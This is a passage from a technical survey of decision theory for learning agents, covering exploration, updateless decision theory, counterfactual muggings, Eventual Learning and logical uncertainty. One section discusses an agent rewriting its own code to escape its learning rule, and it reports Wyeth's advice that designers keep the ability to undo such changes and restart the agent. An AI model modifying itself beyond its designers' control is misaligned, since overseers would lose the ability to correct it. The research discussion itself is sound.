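Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent with a mentor either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this standard is stricter than the usual one in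 learning theory, which allows an agent's total losses to grow as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Here the agent's total extra risk has to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds increases. To keep that total below 1 percent over a million rounds, the agent can add an average risk of only about one in a hundred million per round.

These results don't show how to learn from an adviser when others predict the agent. In Kosoy's model, what happens next depends on the current state and the action, not on the policy that chose the action. An adviser could stop the hitchhiker from refusing to pay in town, but only if the adviser already understood how drivers respond to unreliable travellers.

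### Relying on the agent's own uncertainty

Some decision theorists regard forced exploration as a hack. An agent that is still thinking doesn't yet know what it will do, since it might find a good argument for any of its options. It therefore gives each option some probability, and can work out the consequences of each without dividing by zero or acting at random.

For a decision that comes up only once, this may be enough to make the estimates well defined, but it doesn't make them accurate. The agent estimates an action's value by dividing by the probability that it will take that action, so a probability of 1 percent multiplies any error in the numerator by 100. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which attributes any right turn to a cosmic ray, is uncertain in this way and still learns nothing about the right-hand path.

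In repeated problems, the agent needs to observe results as well as assign probabilities. Uncertainty about its own choice doesn't guarantee that it will ever try an action it rates badly.

### Testing whatever promises more

The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues studied do take such actions, but not at random. Each hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward for every round. The agent estimates its own reward, and its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended option. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what was promised.

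In the 5-and-10 problem, suppose rewards are scaled so that taking the five gives 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1. An agent that always takes the five can't expect more than 0.5 without overestimating its reward, but another hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 for taking the ten. Whenever the agent tests that hypothesis by taking the ten, it gets a reward of 1, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. It must therefore raise its estimate to at least 0.9, which will be accurate only if it usually takes the ten.

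Oesterheld and colleagues built such an agent as an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and none can bid more money than it has. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from being too optimistic in the long run.

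They argue that rationality should not require randomizing. The usual argument for randomizing is that it minimizes regret, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward another option would have given. They show that minimizing regret can mean minimizing the rewards the agent gets.

Targeted tests can still mislead an agent that others predict. Suppose an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor knows its habits but not when it will run a test. The hypothesis "take both boxes and get slightly more than a million" is then correct in every test, so the agent has to adopt it, and the predictor stops filling the box. Traps also remain dangerous, because if a hypothesis predicts a high reward from a fatal action, the agent may have to take that action to test it.

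In games, these learners can do better than logical inductors that explore independently. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two of them can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so two learners can settle on cooperating almost all the time and earn about 3 each. Each learner considers only the current round, so they don't cooperate out of fear of retaliation.

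But each player still has to test the hypothesis "defect and get slightly more than 3". The hypothesis fails only if the other player also defects in at least about half of those tests, the same threshold that the copies faced with shared random draws. The theorem shows that suitably matched learners exist, but not that two learners designed separately would cooperate. It also allows matched learners to settle on patterns barely better than mutual defection.

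### Exploration from greedy training

Training may also lead an agent to explore without a rule that requires it. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed that an agent trained only to maximize reward will learn to explore if its tasks recur, so that what it learns stays useful, if it remembers earlier attempts, and if its training connects early discoveries with later rewards.

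The language model Llama 3.2 3B was trained to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. The odds stayed the same for a random number of attempts and then changed. The table compares the model with an epsilon-exploring learner and a Thompson sampler, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the odds scores 1.

| Average attempts before the odds change | Epsilon-exploration | Thompson sampling | Trained model |
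|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The advantage disappeared when the odds changed after almost every attempt. The model scored 0.55 with a memory of 64 tokens (the units of text it reads), but did no better than chance with a memory of 32.

The third condition was unnecessary for the slot machines, where models trained to optimize only the current attempt performed about as well. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's outputs vary with its history in a way that resembles Thompson sampling, though they haven't established this theoretically. The condition did matter when the model had to cross a grid with holes, where training it to optimize for later attempts too raised its score from 0.41 to 0.67. In some runs, the model never found a goal, or found one early by luck and stopped exploring.

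Randomness also played a larger part in these experiments than the paper's title suggests. The model learned when to explore from training data produced by agents acting entirely at random, and the researchers filled its memory with random attempts before each test. This exploration was harmless because every attempt on the grid started afresh and nobody was predicting the model, so the experiments don't show that greedy training would teach an agent to avoid traps or keep its commitments.

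## Whether exploration can be made updateless

Trying an action is useful only if the result can change what the agent does later. An updateless agent restricts such changes, because it uses its prior to decide in advance how to respond to each possible result, and then keeps to that decision.

Often this is no obstacle. Suppose an agent will face the 5-and-10 problem on 1,000 days. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the ten-dollar bill is worth ten dollars and a 90 percent chance that it is worth nothing. Always taking the five brings in $5,000. Taking the ten on the first day, and continuing only if it pays, has an expected value of

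0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $4,995 = $5,495.50.

An updateless agent therefore tries the ten and, if it pays, keeps taking it. The agent doesn't need a random rule or a new prior, because its policy already specified what to do after either result.

Suppose the agent's prior also gave it an even chance of being born in a foreign country, where people would pay it $20 a day if its policy was to take only fives here. Taking the ten gains at most $5 a day if the agent was born here and loses $20 a day if it was born there. So the agent takes the five every day, even if it knows where it was born and has seen other people spend their tens. It also has no reason to test the ten, because no result would change its choice.

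### Using an observation and replacing the prior

A policy can include a good deal of learning. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the forum user cousin_it described two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing whoever opens it $10,000. A long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent with enough time does the computation and opens the right envelope. Without enough time, it opens neither, because opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average. The agent acts on the result of the computation but still rates its policies by its original prior.

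Replacing the prior is a bigger step, because the agent then rates its policies by new probabilities and may adopt one that the old probabilities rated worse. A commenter who had helped to develop "open-minded" updatelessness gave two original reasons for replacing the prior: the agent may become aware of a possibility that its prior left out, or it may change its mind about what a good prior looks like. In the first case, the agent's old policy doesn't specify what to do about the new possibility, because the agent had never conceived of it.

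Size is another difficulty. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be, much as Alice can trust Bob's judgement. If P is the agent's present probability and Q is the one it will have later, this kind of trust means that

P(X | Q(X) = y) = y.

An agent that learned it would later give X a probability of 70 percent would adopt 70 percent now. In principle, it could treat its later beliefs as another observation and plan a response to each possible set of them. But its present beliefs would then have to represent every possible set, and the later beliefs may be at least as large as the present ones. Demski accepts that this makes planning for everything impractical, but worries that the argument still leaves full updatelessness as the ideal, which the Lizard World example challenges.

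### Lizard World and its relatives

Suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World a weight of w, and the lizards pay R dollars for a policy of refusing Omega on Earth. An updateless agent then refuses if

w × R > (1 − w) × $4,950.

Even if the prior gives the lizards a small weight, a large enough reward could still make refusing Omega the better policy. At a weight of one in a million, the reward would have to be about $5 billion. If there is a limit to how much any reward can matter to the agent, a low enough weight rules this out. A prior broad enough to include these lizards will also include worlds that reward other habits, such as never taking the ten.

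One reader objected that every agent with a prior has this problem. Even an agent that updates might believe that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski agreed, but thought the updateless agent was much worse off. An agent that updates has to take the god hypothesis seriously because the god would be part of the world it lives in, but it can forget about Lizard World as soon as it knows that it lives on Earth. An updateless agent can't forget about Lizard World even then.

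Another reader suggested that worlds that reward a habit may be balanced by worlds that punish it. Demski admitted to overstating the case and no longer claimed that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably fail to learn. But Demski doubted that everything would cancel out, and still expected such worlds to influence the agent, in many situations, more than its knowledge of its own world would.

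Demski used a related example to answer cousin_it. Suppose an agent thinks it's equally likely that it should make puppies or rainbows, and it will observe which is right. If rainbows are right, making them is worth 100. If puppies are right, making them is worth 90, because they are harder to produce. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The agent should obviously make whatever it learns is right, and this policy also has the highest expected value under its prior.

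Now suppose that the value under each hypothesis also includes what the agent would have made if the other hypothesis had been true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The table gives the expected value of each policy under the prior.

| Policy | Counting only the actual world | Counting both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make what the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
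| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what the evidence supports | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, always making rainbows is worth 200 if rainbows are the right goal, and half of that is 100. The best policy therefore ignores the agent's observation, and the agent makes rainbows even after learning that it should make puppies.

Cousin_it asked how such a hypothesis could make sense. Demski replied that an agent might value the results of mathematical computations, some of which are good models of other worlds. But the argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis making sense. A broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, which Demski thinks is hard to exclude without learning.

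### One toss, paid for every week

In Demski's other example, Omega asks for $100 after a coin lands tails, and the agent pays. A week later Omega makes the same offer about the same toss and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which a simulated version of the agent, facing tails, handed over $100.

Under the prior, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, as in the original puzzle. Demski assumes that each dollar matters equally and that later weeks count for somewhat less, which keeps the total finite. An updateless agent therefore pays every week for as long as it exists. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000, even though it has known all along that the coin came up tails.

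Many readers who would pay once will balk at this, but that reaction may not show much. As one commenter pointed out, the case is the same as meeting Omega once and agreeing to a recurring payment. Demski later said that the example persuades mainly people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World makes the point better. The example is still useful for comparing rules about when an agent should stop, because it separates agents that update slowly from agents that never update. An agent that pays on each fresh toss might only be slow to update on the latest result, but an agent will keep paying forever for an old toss only if it never updates on that result.

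### Two conditions for learning

Demski stated two conditions that an agent might meet. Let P₀ be its prior, and let Pₙ be what the prior would become if the agent updated it on everything it had observed by time n.

An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for each n, there comes a time after which all its decisions are best according to Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, its decisions must eventually be best according to its original prior as well as each updated version. This is possible if the coin is tossed afresh every week, because past tosses give no information about future ones, so paying each time is best according to both the prior and the updated beliefs. It is impossible if a single toss is reused every week, because the beliefs from before the toss favour always paying, while those from after it favour always refusing. The condition therefore restricts which priors and problems an updateless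 agent can have.

*Eventual Learning* changes the decision rule instead. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to the beliefs P_{f(t)}, where f grows without bound. The agent acts on old beliefs, but these eventually incorporate every observation.

For example, let f(t) be the base-2 logarithm of t, with time in weeks, and suppose the agent sees the reused toss land tails in week 10. It pays every week until week 1,024, nearly 20 years later, when its working beliefs first include week 10. By then it has made 1,014 payments, and it makes no more. If Omega instead tosses a fresh coin each week, the agent never stops paying, because its working beliefs are always older than the latest toss.

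The drawback of such a slow f is that in week 1,024 the agent judges Omega's honesty, and everything else about the world, from only ten weeks of evidence. It can still respond quickly to anything it planned for under its old beliefs, such as a ten-dollar bill that turns out to be good. It is slow only to apply lessons that those beliefs would have led it to ignore.

A faster f shortens the wait. With f(t) = t − 1, the agent would pay only once for a reused toss but pay for every fresh one. But it would not pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker if payment were due a month after the rescue, because by then it would have updated on being in town. With f(t) = t, which the definition also allows, the agent updates on everything immediately and never pays Omega. As in policy selection, someone has to judge how long the agent should wait.

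Demski proposed Eventual Learning to show how easily an updateless agent can refuse to learn, not as a requirement of rationality. It is an open problem whether any broad prior lets the standard updateless agent satisfy these conditions.

### Bargaining over the toss

Garrabrant and Diffractor separately suggested a different reason for stopping, based on treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* works out an example in which Omega will make its offer five times about one toss and the agent starts with $500. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, the agreement maximizes the product of what the parties end up with, provided that each would have nothing without an agreement.

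| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best bargain is to pay twice. Maximizing expected money would mean paying all five times.

The result holds only if the agent starts with little money. If it starts with $2,000, the product is highest when it pays every time, so the model makes the agent stop only when the payments would take much of what it has. Demski also notes that the tails side gets nothing from Omega's offer and would have no reason to agree to it except as part of a larger deal. The idea is attractive because it might limit worlds like the lizards', which demand a great deal from all the others, but nobody has yet worked out a full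 version.

### Would the agent undo its own learning?

The main objection to Eventual Learning is that an agent would want to stop following it. Before the reused toss, the agent can foresee that it will quit paying in week 1,024. By its current beliefs, quitting will forfeit $4,950 a week, so it has reason to rewrite its own code or sign a contract that forces it to keep paying. An imagined critic in Demski's post argues that an agent that updates will want to make itself updateless, while one that stays updateless but has a prior that limits how much one world can depend on another is deluding itself, unless reality has the same limits.

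Demski replied that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would stay updateless either. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will preserve it when it modifies itself or builds a successor, and in 2024 Demski knew of no tiling theorem for updateless decision theory. An agent with a broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance, and if human theorists can see that updatelessness interferes with learning, a rational agent might see it too. Demski's *Understanding Trust* has since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of the theory, so the point about missing proofs is weaker than it was.

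For tiling results to hold, however, Demski thought the theory would have to assume that the world responds only to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it. One commenter considered this a big assumption, and not one to rely on in practice, because an agent's decision to bind itself now may be correlated with different things from the decision it would make later. For example, a person might decide now whether to program a machine to take some action, or leave the decision to the machine, which would make it a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's choice is probably correlated with the choices of other evolved creatures, and the machine's with those of other advanced machines. The person might then have good reason not to leave the decision to the machine, even if both are updateless.

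Demski also replied that an agent outside a puzzle may be unsure which prior it ought to have. The puzzles stipulate that the agent's prior is right, and in that case the agent does at least as well by being updateless and the critic's objection succeeds. The critic agreed that if designers had narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, they would want an AI to find out which was correct and act on that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors.

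Demski offered only partial answers to the charge of delusion. Researchers who study learning often assume a world without traps, though they don't believe in one, because they can prove little otherwise. They could likewise assume that worlds have only limited influence on one another. An agent with finite computing power can also believe in only a limited number of specific connections between worlds at a time, so limited agents might satisfy the assumption automatically.

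### Committing later, with more knowledge

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, criticizes the updateless ideal more directly. Agents with different reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, so a poor prior does limited harm to an agent that updates. An updateless agent lacks this protection because it keeps acting on an earlier prior. Wyeth reports that updateless theorists disagree about how early that prior should be. On the strictest view, it should date from before the agent existed, since others may have studied the agent's code when deciding whether to build it, but at that point the agent knows nothing about the universe. If the agent must also act on its early mathematical beliefs, it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

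*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a companion post, compares the loss to a tax. An agent with a very broad prior uses resources from this universe to make deals with universes that its designers know are not their own.

Wyeth's alternative is an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to choose a policy for its future self. Forum writers call the result "Son of EDT". This fits well with exploration, because the agent could spend years learning what its actions do and how others respond before it commits. It would then pay Omega in the kinds of muggings it had anticipated, but it would have no reason to commit to paying over a coin toss it had already seen.

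When the agent commits now matters as much as its prior did before, because anything it learns after committing can affect its actions only as its policy allows. Wyeth acknowledges that an agent able to rewrite itself from creation may commit while it still knows almost nothing, and so inherit many of the problems of updatelessness. Thinking before it commits should at least help it avoid some mathematical mistakes. Wyeth advises against giving a new agent the means to modify itself unless its designers can undo the changes and restart it.

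### Can an agent have both?

Vanessa Kosoy thinks that an agent can't learn if it stays perfectly loyal to its prior. To learn, it must eventually act on something like updated beliefs, and it can't do that while still letting a world that its evidence has excluded influence its choices. Kosoy compares this to the problem of traps, where a cautious agent has to rely on its prior about which actions might be fatal, so it fails to discover some of its opportunities.

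Kosoy proposes that an agent keep acting on its prior about physical facts but learn about logical ones. It would pay Omega in a problem decided by a coin flip, but in one decided by a digit of π, it would eventually act on the digit's actual value. Taken literally, this means Lizard World remains just as much of a problem, because which planet an agent was born on is a physical fact. Kosoy has turned the idea into a formal criterion and believes it implies something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't proved this.

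Martín Soto's "slow-learning policy selection" instead draws the line by learning speed. It treats the early stage of policy selection as a small agent that advises a big one and learns more slowly. If the small agent recommends paying Omega, the big agent will pay for a long time, until the small agent changes its recommendation. Eventual Learning applies the same idea to observations. Soto believes that any problem this method can't solve is unsolvable in principle, because an agent can't let a fact change its behaviour and also keep the advantages of ignoring it.

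In the debate under Demski's post, a commenter made a similar point about Demski's hope for a compromise. An agent can pay on some of Omega's repeated requests and refuse on others, but on any single request it either responds to the toss or doesn't. The commenter also asked how an agent could know that an update was safe, since someone might punish it for revising even its view of which prior to endorse. Demski was content to assume in a theorem that this wouldn't happen, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. By paying a limited number of times, an agent would get some of the gains from updatelessness without giving up too much in any one world. The two agreed about what is possible on a single request, but disagreed about whether general theory could add much more or whether progress would come from studying people's particular beliefs and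 situations.

### A clue that is safe to read

Even a loyal agent can learn some things before choosing a policy, and Diffractor gave an example in which doing so improves the result. Omega will run a mugging on a bit that is 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the bit is 1, the agent gets $2, provided it would have paid had the bit been 0. Beforehand, the agent may look at a clue, which is also 0 or 1 with equal chance and matches the bit 75 percent of the time.

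An agent that ignores the clue and always pays gets

½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

on average. If the clue is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, it is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. So the agent does better to pay only when the clue is 1, which earns an average of ½ × $1.25 = $0.625.

This is true only if Omega keeps the clue the same when it works out what the agent would have done. Suppose instead that when the bit is 1, Omega imagines a situation in which both the bit and the clue are 0. Then the best and worst policies swap.

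| The agent pays | Omega keeps the real clue | Omega imagines a clue of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Only if the clue is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
| Only if the clue is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, an agent that updates on the clue before choosing its policy will always refuse. If the clue is 1, nothing it does can affect its reward, since Omega asks only about a clue of 0. If the clue is 0, the bit is probably 0 too, and paying loses 25 cents on average. The agent gets nothing, although a policy chosen before it saw the clue could have earned $0.625. The agent can still look at the clue, since that policy uses it too, but it should not let the clue change how it rates its policies.

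Diffractor proved a general version. Let x be the information that the agent may learn first, y the event that the mugging is about, π a policy for responding to y, and r(π, y) the reward. Then

E[ max over π of E(r(π, y) | x) ] ≥ max over π of E[ r(π, y) ].

The left side is the average result of learning x and then choosing the best policy. In the example, it equals $0.625. The right side is the best result from a policy that does not depend on x, and it equals $0.50. The inequality holds because, for each value of x, the best policy given x does at least as well as any policy fixed beforehand, so it also does at least as well on average.

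The important assumption, implicit in the notation, is that the reward depends only on y and the policy the agent adopts after seeing the real x, not on what the agent would have done had x been different. The probability of each x must also be independent of the policy. Alice can therefore check the weather before deciding how to play her card game, but she can't safely look at her card first, because Bob's guess depends on what she would have done with the other card. An agent in Newcomb's problem also shouldn't learn the prediction before choosing its policy.

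Diffractor concluded that an advanced agent will first update on everything it won't be penalized for knowing, and then select a policy. The agent can't learn from the theorem which facts these are, but exploration can help it find out. If the agent picks whole policies at random before it sees the clue, and Omega can foresee its picks, the agent can tell from its average earnings which column of the table it is in.

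### Whose beliefs to use

An agent's own reasoning also counts as information, and it is hard to plan for. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, part of Diffractor's 2024 series, considers an agent that must work out how its choices affect other situations. The agent may reach different conclusions at different times, so its earlier and later selves can work against each other.

The general argument for letting the later self decide is that it will know more. If $10 is in one of two boxes, choosing now is worth $5 on average, while choosing after learning which box holds it is worth $10. The argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than the later self will, on average, estimate that action to be worth. This assumption fails if the agent's opponent can see a commitment made today but is too weak to predict tomorrow's decision, as in Agent Simulates Predictor, or if the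 agent can foresee that its later estimates will be wrong.

Diffractor's rule is to use the most recent beliefs that came early enough. For ordinary future effects of an action, the agent uses its present beliefs. For effects on a world it now knows isn't actual, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know how things would turn out. In a mugging, that is the self just before the coin toss, with everything it has learned about Omega. A much earlier self would have preferred to wait to decide until it knew more, and a self after the toss no longer cares about the heads outcome.

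This would let an agent learn about Omega for years and still pay. It is less clear how to apply the rule when an agent learns something gradually, because there is no single moment when it finds out. Evidence about being on Earth and not in Lizard World would presumably arrive this way. The rule also isn't absolute, since an agent that made a promise with one life at stake may break it if keeping it would destroy the world.

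The same post describes an agent that estimates from experience how much a habit such as keeping secrets is worth overall, instead of tracing exactly how the habit benefits it in every other situation. With two possible actions, two possible observations and ten steps, this reduces the numbers the agent must track from around two million to around two thousand. The total still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Diffractor could not get the method to work with a logical inductor.

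### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Mathematical facts are the hardest case for deciding what an agent may safely learn. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued early on that agents should treat them like coin flips. A programmer who thinks the millionth digit of π is equally likely to be odd or even, and who must write an agent's code before finding out, should write an agent that pays even when Omega shows it a proof of the digit.

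Omega then has to know what the agent would have done had the digit been different. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* points out that Omega can't learn this by predicting the agent, because the 10,001st digit is a 5 and an accurate prediction will show the agent finding an odd digit. Omega could instead simulate the agent and alter the agent's calculations so that the digit comes out even. But a discussion under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* notes that there is no principled way to identify which parts of the agent's thinking to alter.

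Diffractor came to doubt that the question has a definite answer after studying universal inductors, which resemble logical inductors but have not been given any theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that they can't serve as a prior for these muggings because a powerful one already has the digits of π built into its probabilities. The full sequence of digits follows a short rule, so it is simpler and more probable than a sequence that matches π for a long time and then departs from it.

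Diffractor imagined giving such an inductor the beginning of π and then subjecting it to a counterfactual mugging over a distant digit, with the same payoffs of $2 and $1. If the digit is really 1, the inductor is nearly certain of this, so it can adopt a policy of paying if it sees a 0 at almost no expected cost. It then collects $2 from Omega, which shows the false 0 only to a simulation of the inductor. If the digit is really 0, the inductor refuses to pay and loses nothing.

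The obvious objection is that Omega should falsify the agent's calculations as well as the digit. Diffractor replied that this is much harder than it sounds, because while some of the inductor's traders compute π in well-known ways, others use methods nobody has discovered yet, work on encrypted numbers, or check themselves for tampering. To make the false digit consistent, Omega would have to falsify more and more of mathematics.

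If Omega changes only the calculations it can recognize, the result depends on details unrelated to the agent's choices. Suppose two inductors use different methods to calculate a digit of π that is actually 1. The first uses an obscure method that Omega misses, so in the simulation it still believes the digit is 1, pays, and earns the reward. The second uses a standard method that Omega alters, so it believes the digit is 0, refuses, and gets nothing. Diffractor considered such a problem unfair and suggested that an agent facing it is really trying to control a computation inside Omega. On this view, the agent need not care about mathematically impossible worlds.

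Two replies under the post limit what this shows. One is that a mugging over mathematics is supposed to concern a question the agent can't yet answer when it chooses its policy, whereas the inductor in Diffractor's example has effectively unlimited time to compute the digit. An agent that couldn't compute the digit couldn't tell which policy would lose it nothing.

The other reply describes a mugging in which nobody falsifies anything. Suppose no one can learn anything about the 10^10th digit of π in 10^5 steps of computation, but anyone can compute it in 10^100. Everyone starts with 10^5 steps, which Omega uses to estimate the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone has 10^100 steps and computes the digit. If it is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay Omega $1.

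An agent that is sure to pay, and that Omega expects to pay, has an initial expected value of

½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50,

while one that is sure to refuse gets nothing. Omega doesn't need to simulate a world with different mathematics. It only has to make a forecast about a case that, as far as anyone can tell at the time, may be the real one.

This answers Diffractor's doubt for digits the agent can't yet compute when it chooses its policy. It doesn't settle how the agent should treat mathematics it already knows, where Omega would again have to invent a false world. An agent can also learn to pay in this version by experimenting, but only if it picks its trial policies within the first 10^5 steps, while Omega can still take them into account.
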